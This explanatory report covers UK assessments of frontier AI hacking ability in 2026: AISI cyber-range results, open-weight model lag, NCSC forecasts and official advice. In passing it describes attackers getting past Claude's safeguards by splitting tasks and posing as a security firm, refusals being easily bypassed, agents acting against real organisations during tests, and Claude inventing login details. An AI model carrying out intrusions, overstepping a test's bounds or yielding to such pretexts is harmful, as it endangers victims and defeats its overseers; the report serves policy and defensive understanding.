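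The Institute divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. It counts a run as a complete success only if the agent reaches the final objective, but it also records how many steps the agent completed, which is useful for comparing models when none of them can finish. The steps may differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 of them has not necessarily done half the work.

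Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens. In the April tests, models were still making progress as they approached that limit, and the Institute expected them to improve further with a higher one. An agent that fails a run might therefore have succeeded with more tokens.

The Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This indicates the amount of work, but a person and a model may find different steps difficult. The Institute calculates the cost of a run from the tokens used and the developer's advertised prices. At those prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. This covers only the use of the model, not the work of building the agent's software or, for a criminal, of choosing a victim and making money from the attack.

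### Results on The Last Ones

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models when it was released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every step, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten.

Mythos Preview's results varied widely between runs. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so in most runs Mythos Preview stalled not much later than the older model.

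GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten runs later that month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the Institute's view that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. According to gentic.news, the Institute also warned that hacking ability was emerging from general improvements in AI. If so, a developer could produce a model that is good at hacking just by making it better at programming and at sustained work.

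In May the Institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The Institute had also tested the models on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on this range because it got stuck in the ordinary office IT systems, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the May figures.

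| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 of 32 steps | – |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first results | 2 of 10 runs | – |
| GPT-5.5, May results | 3 of 10 runs | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

Ten runs are too few to measure small differences. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the older one in three of ten. If the two were equally good, chance alone would give the newer version at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, is another reason to think the improvement was real.

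Even a success rate of three in ten can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 83%. A failed attempt in a simulation costs only money, but on a real network it might alert the victim and make the next attempt harder.

The Last Ones had no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It also had no active defenders and none of the defensive software that many companies use. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

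By then the old tests were becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models, and the Institute needed harder ranges. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had departed so sharply from earlier trends that forecasts based on those trends had become unreliable.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The designers considered how someone might attack the network and followed many standard defensive practices.

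The most important change was that nobody planted a route through Zero Energy. An agent that searched The Last Ones thoroughly enough would find weaknesses the designers had left for it, but on Zero Energy it had to find weaknesses the designers did not know about or had failed to remove. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the purpose as testing whether models can find and exploit an unplanned route without human help.

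The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

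An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though the Institute thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The newer Astra model took a little over a third of its predecessor's median time and cost about 40% as much. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took almost three times as long, though several headlines, including Constantin's, gave the five-hour figure. Even at $168, the cost of using the model would deter few criminals.

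Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months of preparation. That compares the time needed to break into a network with the time needed to build it. The relevant comparison would be with the time a team of skilled human attackers would need on the same range.

Both Astra models also carried out what the Institute called "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This suggests that the models did not succeed merely by trying a long list of well-known methods.

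OpenAI's highest rating for a model's hacking ability is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The Institute said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are good evidence that the models meet the second criterion, though they come from a single simulated target. They are not direct evidence about the first, which concerns real systems. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", which is consistent with that model's failure on Zero Energy.

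The Institute had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models "blew through" the range on the first attempt. The Institute had already raised its forecasts of progress several times in 2026 and saw no sign that the acceleration was slowing. After the results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs can show

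A perfect score does not prove that a model will always succeed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were *p* and the runs were independent, the probability of succeeding in all 12 runs would be *p*^12. That probability is about 28% for a true rate of 90%, and 1 in 4,096 for a true rate of 50%.

Statisticians often look for the lowest success rate that remains reasonably compatible with a result. By the usual 95% standard, this is the rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5%:

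- For 12 of 12, *p*^12 = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%.
- For 11 of 11, *p*^11 = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/11), or about 76%.

These are one-sided lower bounds, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 100%, and GPT-6 Astra's from about 76% to 100%. The ranges almost coincide, so the runs are no evidence that either model succeeds more often, though the newer one is faster and cheaper.

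The calculation leaves out GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run, which is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model. If the Institute had counted the run as a failure, the result would have been 11 successes out of 12, and the lower bound would have fallen to about 66%.

A string of failures needs the same caution, since twelve in a row, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol was much less reliable than the Astra models under these conditions, but its result does not show that it could never solve the range.

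A more important limitation is that all the runs took place on one network. The 23 successes are strong evidence that the Astra models can break into Zero Energy, but Zero Energy is only one well-protected company. Another hundred runs there would estimate the success rate more precisely but wouldn't show whether the same models could break into a bank or a hospital. Testing them on ten different networks would reveal more about that.

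### How the tests differ from a real attack

The Institute tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking disabled. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public would not have access to this version. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber security requests and limited a more permissive version to vetted security specialists, whose use it monitors.

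The results are therefore most relevant to someone who has defeated the safeguards, stolen the model or obtained special access. Defeating the safeguards is realistic, since by February 2025 the Institute had done so with every model it had tested. Other developers, including some that publish their models' parameters, may also build models with the same level of ability.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, which The Last Ones lacked, but no security team to watch the network and respond. The test therefore did not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access after discovery or do serious damage. GPT-6.2 Astra was active for more than 15 hours in a typical run, which might give an alert team time to notice and stop it. A real company would have less of this advantage over the simulated one if nobody was on duty at night.

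A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the Institute had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because the test was a poor measure of entry, the second of the four stages in a typical intrusion, though a much better measure of movement through the network. The lower bounds of 78% and 76% also apply only to the test as run, including the error.

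The models were strong in those later stages, although in January 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to help attackers least with lateral movement. The forecast covered only two years, so the results do not refute it. But it is no longer a safe guide to what AI can do, because an agent that gets from a foothold to its goal without help can do the part that was supposed to remain difficult. In the next version of the range, the Institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

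Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so the test could be easier or harder than a real attack. A small network is simpler to explore but has fewer machines where someone might have made a mistake. An agent also cannot exploit careless employees, as many real intruders do.

**Internet access.** The models had no internet access during the test, so they lacked information and tools that a real attacker could use. In the July 2026 test that led to the Institute's inquiry into Mythos 5, agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, though investigators found no evidence of resulting harm. The Institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating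 dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume.

The Institute called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' abilities, since they solved the range every time and might have solved a harder one. It describes the danger to a real company less well, because the models faced no defenders and started from a favourable position. They might do worse against an organisation that watches its network closely.

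### How far open-weight models lag behind

The safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models protect the public only while nobody can get similar abilities elsewhere. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can never withdraw it. The Institute therefore measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models, whose parameters are private.

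The Institute measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding a closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on single-skill tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag was four months. In July the Institute estimated the general lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

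| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single-skill tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row does not fit the Institute's headline estimate of four to seven months. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking in its time. The estimate describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, more accurately than it describes DeepSeek V4-Pro.

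Both models lagged further on the range than on the single-skill tasks. This may be because open-weight models can learn individual hacking skills faster than they learn to plan and carry out a long attack. The Institute treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was poor at sustained work.

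The open-weight models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for either Claude Opus model. An attacker could pay for roughly 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs would be little use against a target that the cheaper model can never break into, but they might matter a great deal against many poorly protected ones. Safeguards hardly impeded the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the Institute easily got around the refusals. The Institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

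The July estimate compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February 2026, so it left out the large advances that came later with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Nobody yet knew whether open-weight developers could match those advances as quickly as they had matched earlier ones.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

The Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July. Moonshot had announced the model but was not due to publish its parameters until the end of the month. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, which the study did not name.

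One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete, working exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). NIST is the American standards agency that houses the Center. Attackers need this skill to exploit known vulnerabilities, and the NCSC had been almost certain that AI would help them do so.

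A gap of 44 percentage points is consistent with a lag of only four to seven months if the best closed models improved abruptly during that time. A model four to seven months behind the leaders in July would match the leaders of December 2025 to March 2026, and the large advances came in April. The score gap measures how much less a model can do today, but the lag is more useful to a company deciding how quickly to improve its defences because it indicates how long the difference may last.

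In October 2026 Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The lag was four months, or five counting to November, when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters. The Institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed the Institute's hardest range.

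This largely answers the question left open in July, since an open-weight model has now caught up with a closed one released after the spring advances. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability will become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. This projection is rough because it assumes that Chinese developers can match the latest advance as quickly as the previous one and will keep publishing their best models.

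## How the forecasts compare with attacks seen by late 2026

By late 2026 attackers were using AI agents to find and exploit old weaknesses faster and more often, much as the NCSC had forecast in May 2025. Many of its judgements have held so far, partly because they only required existing trends to continue. Its judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" has not been proved wrong, but events have weakened the reasoning behind it. The size of the increase in attacks is harder to establish, because the NCSC's word for it, "marked", is vague and its latest annual count of incidents ends just before the increase began.

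### From record patching to a "marked rise"

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both hacking and cyber defence within months. The first visible change was that software makers issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September.

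Experts had still not seen the predicted rise in cyberattacks at the start of November, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

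These are counts of flaws that somebody found and fixed, so they are better evidence of how defenders use AI than of how attackers do. Attackers could still exploit these flaws later on machines whose owners are slow to install the fixes.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", the NCSC's term for software that connects an AI model to hacking tools and lets the model choose what to try next. Developers created these frameworks for red teaming (authorised practice attacks), but attackers run them with a cheap open-weight model or with a commercial model accessed through illegal resellers.

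Attackers who compromised the European Commission in October reportedly used Artex, the most prominent framework. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC named five other frameworks, including PentAGI and Darkmoon, and expected the specific tools in use to change.

Compared with a person working without them, these agents are faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also "noisy", meaning easy to detect, although later frameworks may be stealthier.

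The reports of September and early November may be consistent with the one of 24 November. AI-assisted attacks could have risen markedly, but by much less than the number of fixes. Victims also take time to discover and report an intrusion. Some of the rise in AI-assisted attacks may reflect better recognition of AI use, since noisy tools with known names are easier to identify than a criminal asking a chatbot for advice.

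### The annual review's counts

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026, the period its 2026 annual review covers, according to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. Of these, 337 needed the NCSC's support and 80 were "nationally significant". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* gives the figures for the year before.

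| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Needed the NCSC's support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost 2,000 | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Between 2025 and 2026, reports rose by 6%, but incidents needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant ones by 61%. Taken at face value, these figures show that the most serious attacks became much rarer in a year when AI models became much better at hacking. This is evidence against the idea that AI had already caused a surge in serious incidents by the summer. The review's period ended on 31 August, so its figures cannot be used to check the rise reported in November.

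A fall that large may mean the NCSC was no longer counting the same thing. In 2025 "nationally significant" meant the three most severe of its incident categories, and it is unclear whether the definition or its application had changed by 2026. Yet by April 2026 Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* had reported Horne as saying that the number of incidents remained "fairly steady" compared with the 204 in the previous review. That total averages 17 a month, and at that rate the NCSC would have passed 80 by the end of January. Horne may have meant a different count, or the NCSC may later have graded incidents more strictly.

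The count is a poor measure of AI's effect because it rose from 89 to 204 the year before and then fell by more than half, while AI improved throughout.

Horne also said in a lecture at RUSI that between January and May 2026 the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), attributes all of them to hostile states, but Horne traced only about three-quarters of such attacks over the past year to states. If that share held from January to May, states were behind roughly 150 of the 200. At least 120 of the 200 must have fallen below "nationally significant", since only 80 incidents in the whole year reached that level.

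Most successful attacks in the review used familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. This fits the NCSC's forecast that AI would improve existing methods, but the pattern would be the same if AI had made no difference.

### Verdicts on the judgements of May 2025

The table compares the 2025 judgements with what attackers have done, not with how models perform in tests. "Held" means the predicted development has already happened. "Too early" means there is not enough evidence yet and the forecast period, which runs to 2027, is not over.

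| Judgement and probability phrase | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threats become more frequent and intense (almost certain) | A "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September | Held on frequency; too early on intensity |
| Finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant use of AI (highly likely) | Attackers' agents search for weaknesses quickly and at scale | Held so far |
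| Attackers get better at exploiting known vulnerabilities (almost certain) | Agents exploit familiar weaknesses faster than people do | Held |
| The time from disclosure to exploitation falls further (almost certain) | The NCSC reports faster attacks but gives no number of days | Too early |
| Skilled groups get better at finding and using zero-days (highly likely) | The attacks reported in November used no new weaknesses | Too early |
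| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag (realistic possibility) | 200 incidents in five months, but no comparable earlier figure | Too early |
| A divide opens between systems that keep pace and those that do not (almost certain) | Attackers succeed mainly where basic protections are missing | Held |
| More states and other groups gain access to AI tools (highly likely) | Criminals and state-sponsored groups both use Artex | Held |
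| AI in the UK's own systems gives attackers more to attack (almost certain) | The NCSC's November report concerned ordinary weaknesses | Too early |
| Automation helps skilled attackers to avoid detection and work at scale (highly likely) | Agents work at scale but are easy to detect | Held on scale; too early on evasion |
| Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks (unlikely) | People still made the main decisions in the best-documented case | Too early; reasoning overtaken |

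Several of the judgements that held were unlikely to be wrong when the NCSC made them in May 2025. A more impressive prediction in the same assessment was that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration-testing tools, then sell the results as a service. Attackers did use network-testing software against real victims, and a criminal market in access to models developed. The NCSC was less accurate about safeguards, because attackers who use open-weight models often have little need to get around any.

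The NCSC's forecast about zero-days assumed that the gains would go to skilled groups that could fine-tune a model or build their own. By late 2026 that assumption looked weak, because general-purpose models could find new flaws. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October AI helped somebody discover two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites rely on. The flaws could in theory have let an intruder take control of a web server without a password, and governments and companies rushed to install the fixes. This is good evidence that AI can find serious zero-days, but not that attackers have been using it to do so.

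The NCSC's view that only highly capable states could exploit AI's "full potential" in the near term now looks doubtful, because developers of open-weight models have since paid for much of the training and attackers can download the trained models. States may still be better at choosing targets, staying hidden and using what they steal.

### How much people still direct

Anthropic described two cases in 2025 that help test the forecast on automation. In August it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The agent broke into networks, helped decide which data to take and wrote the ransom demands, but a person ran the operation.

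The other case went further, with Anthropic reporting in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to work for a security firm. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work, including reconnaissance, writing exploits and collecting passwords. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in.

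Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which limited its independence because the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic published few technical details that would let outsiders check its percentages. A share of "work" is also hard to measure, because choosing a target may take one person a minute and still matter more than thousands of automated steps.

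It is unclear how much people directed the Artex attack on the European Commission. The frameworks can carry out long sequences of actions unaided, but someone has to choose their targets and decide how to use the resulting access.

The most complete examples of unsupervised intrusion so far were accidents. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Because no attacker planned these intrusions, they show what agents can do outside a simulation but not how criminals behave.

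The NCSC's forecast was about fully automated, end-to-end, advanced attacks, and none of these examples was all three. People made the main decisions in the espionage campaign. The agents in the summer incidents mostly used simple methods. OpenAI's models broke into Zero Energy, the Institute's best-defended simulated network at the time, without human help, but they started with a foothold inside it.

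The forecast has therefore held so far. The NCSC's further statement that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" is much less well supported than it was in May 2025, because agents have now carried out each part of an advanced intrusion without direction. They have not yet carried out all the parts together against a real target, but combining them looks like a smaller step than any already taken. An organisation planning for 2027 would be unwise to rely on a judgement that predates all this evidence.

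### The forecast to 2028

The NCSC published its third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026. It covers current trends in AI-enabled threats and projections to 2028. The annual review, published on 3 November, gives the NCSC's main judgements for the same period, though the full assessment may word them differently.

| Subject | May 2025, to 2027 | November 2026, to 2028 |
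|---|---|---|
| General effect | Almost certain to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient | Highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency |
| New methods | Existing methods improve; no new kinds of attack | Existing methods improve and spread |
| Ransomware | Not mentioned | Highly likely that an attack on critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware |
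| States | No country named | Highly likely that China, Russia and others will routinely use AI in cyber operations |

The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which summarises the review's AI chapter, says that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' aims but highly likely to change how efficiently they pursue them. "Highly likely" is weaker than the "almost certainly" used in 2025, which is odd because the evidence grew over the following 18 months. The change is probably one of wording rather than a sign of new doubts, because the review also calls it "almost certain" that AI will multiply attackers' abilities.

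The review differs most clearly from the 2025 text in forecasting a particular kind of event. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reported the judgement that a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure was highly likely to involve AI-powered malware by 2028. This forecast is easier to check than one of greater "intensity".

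The forecast's terms still need defining. If malware counts as "AI-powered" whenever a criminal used a chatbot to write part of it, such an attack may well have happened already, because the NCSC was almost certain in 2025 that attackers were using AI for basic malware. A probability of only 80% to 90% makes more sense if the NCSC meant malware that uses an AI model while it runs, perhaps to choose its next step inside the network. It is also unclear whether a failed attack would count, or whether "by 2028" includes that year.

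The press office again removed the uncertainty. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* press release says that the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", but under the underlying judgement there is a roughly 10% to 20% chance that the ransomware attack it describes will not happen.

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a related NCSC forecast from the summer that, by 2028, attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. In 2025 the NCSC had been almost certain that AI would improve the exploitation of known vulnerabilities. The newer forecast also requires attacks at scale on essential services, so the NCSC could reasonably give it a lower probability without having become less worried.

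Horne also named countries, which the 2025 assessment had not done. He said China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure and was in the best position to do so. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied similar accusations. If Anthropic identified the espionage group correctly, one Chinese state-sponsored group was already using AI heavily in 2025, so whether the forecast about states is correct depends on how often they must use AI for the NCSC to call it "routine".

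It is unclear whether the NCSC still considers fully automated advanced attacks unlikely, but it has changed its tone about what models can do. In January 2024 its chief executive called the expected change "evolutionary not revolutionary". On 1 December 2026, the day the Institute announced the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A week earlier it had said that attackers' agents were exploiting nothing new. Both statements can be true because the best models are well ahead of the tools that most attackers use. That gap suggests that the attacks of autumn 2026 are a poor guide to those of 2027, when models as capable as the ones in the December tests may be available to download.

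### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He began by citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

An attacker's agent can check whether the exploit worked or the malware connected back to its operator, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. A defender's agent often has no such signal. If there are no break-ins in the week after it adds a firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

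Mistakes also tend to do more harm to defenders than to attackers. When an attack fails, the attacker usually loses little and the agent moves on. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad fix can disconnect every remote worker and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which keeps much of the defence at human speed.

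He thought defenders could still use AI, starting with low-risk work such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. They could judge riskier uses by how far the effects would reach and whether those effects could be reversed. But he considered automating defensive actions safely an unsolved problem, and wrote that organisations could not wait for a solution.

In its annual review six weeks later, the NCSC was more hopeful, writing that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, so they can install sensors, decide what normal behaviour looks like and change anything they dislike. An intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network without doing anything that looks wrong. The autumn's agents were noisy, which supports this view, since an agent that tries everything is easy to notice on a monitored network.

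The best argument for defenders, though, concerns software flaws. Chismon's point about clear signals also applies to defenders looking for vulnerabilities, because a test exploit gives them the same signal it gives an attacker. Defenders can also search the source code and fix what they find. One fix can protect every user who installs it, while an attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

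In a government pilot called Project DROMOS, officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks. The pilot was due to last four weeks, but the government extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical, Martin reported. The record numbers of software fixes came before the reported rise in attacks, which suggests that software makers made good use of AI before most attackers did.

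Chismon's argument is much stronger once a fix exists. Somebody still has to install it on a hospital's or a factory's computers, and the fear of breaking something causes delay. More fixes can even harm a slow organisation, because each one reveals to attackers another flaw that the organisation has not patched. A thousand fixes in a month is more than 30 a day, and few IT departments could test that many by hand.

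AI therefore seems to help software makers and attackers most, and to put more pressure on the organisations that use the software. The NCSC plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy, defensive work that AI already does well. It will spend another £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. Blocking attacks is harder than finding vulnerabilities, because an agent that blocks the wrong traffic can cause the disruption Chismon described.

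The time defenders have may matter as much as technique. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed models by about four to seven months. Software makers that get the closed models first have that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can search for them with a downloaded model of similar ability. Customers must install the fixes within the same period, and those running software that its maker no longer supports will get no fixes.

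## What organisations and AI developers have been told or required to do

The British government has responded to AI-assisted hacking mainly with non-binding advice. A bill before Parliament would impose legal duties on companies that run essential services and on some of their suppliers, but most of those duties may not take effect until about 2028. Developers of frontier AI cooperate with the government voluntarily, and ministers have not produced the law they once promised to cover these developers.

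### The code for securing AI systems

DSIT published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Kyle renamed the Institute. The code is about protecting AI systems from attackers, which is what DSIT had meant by "AI security" in 2023. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Under the code, developers and the organisations that run AI systems should assess the threats to those systems, keep track of their models and data, check their suppliers, test a system before release and monitor its behaviour afterwards.

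The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the code. ETSI, a European body that sets standards for telecoms and computing, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223. That standard is also voluntary, but it could gain some force through contracts, since a bank or hospital can refuse to buy from a supplier that does not meet it.

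The code would have done little to stop the attacks of autumn 2026 because it is not aimed at customers who use a working model to attack someone else. It helps companies prevent outsiders from hijacking their chatbots.

Hijacking became more dangerous as companies gave AI agents access to their files and accounts. In August 2026 the NCSC recommended tight access controls, human oversight and "sandboxing", which means running the agent in an isolated environment (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). These measures limit the damage whether an attacker takes over the agent or it goes wrong by itself.

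### Advice on frontier AI in 2026

The Five Eyes alliance issued its joint statement on 22 June 2026, addressed to leaders as well as technical staff. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, in a line Martin quoted. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists five recommended actions. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* lists the same five and attributes them to the NCSC.

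On 1 December, after two OpenAI models broke into the Institute's best-defended test network, Peter Haigh wrote on the NCSC website that AI had changed the "risk calculus for all organisations". His post covers much the same ground as the June statement but is more demanding, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* shows.

| Subject | Five Eyes, June 2026 | NCSC, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
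| Internet exposure | Limit unnecessary connections and isolate systems that do not need them | Disconnect whatever does not need the internet; put many other systems behind identity checks or a private network |
| Software fixes | Speed up and set priorities | Fix internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)" |
| Old systems | Treat unsupported systems as strategic liabilities | Replace or remove any that staff cannot scan, patch or monitor |
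| Logins | Limit access, use strong authentication and review permissions | Use passkeys, or a second check besides the password where passkeys are unavailable |
| Incidents | Test response plans and assume breaches will occur | Monitor continuously, rehearse the response and keep tested backups |

(A passkey is a login stored on the user's device, which a fake website cannot trick the user into typing.)

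The NCSC put internet exposure first, which makes sense because a fix protects a system only after the software's maker has issued it, whereas taking a system off the internet makes it harder to attack through any flaw, including undiscovered ones. It also leaves fewer machines to patch in a hurry. New Zealand's NCSC similarly tells organisations to begin by finding out what systems they have and which are reachable from the internet. Administrators' login pages, old systems and the computers that control physical equipment are the most urgent.

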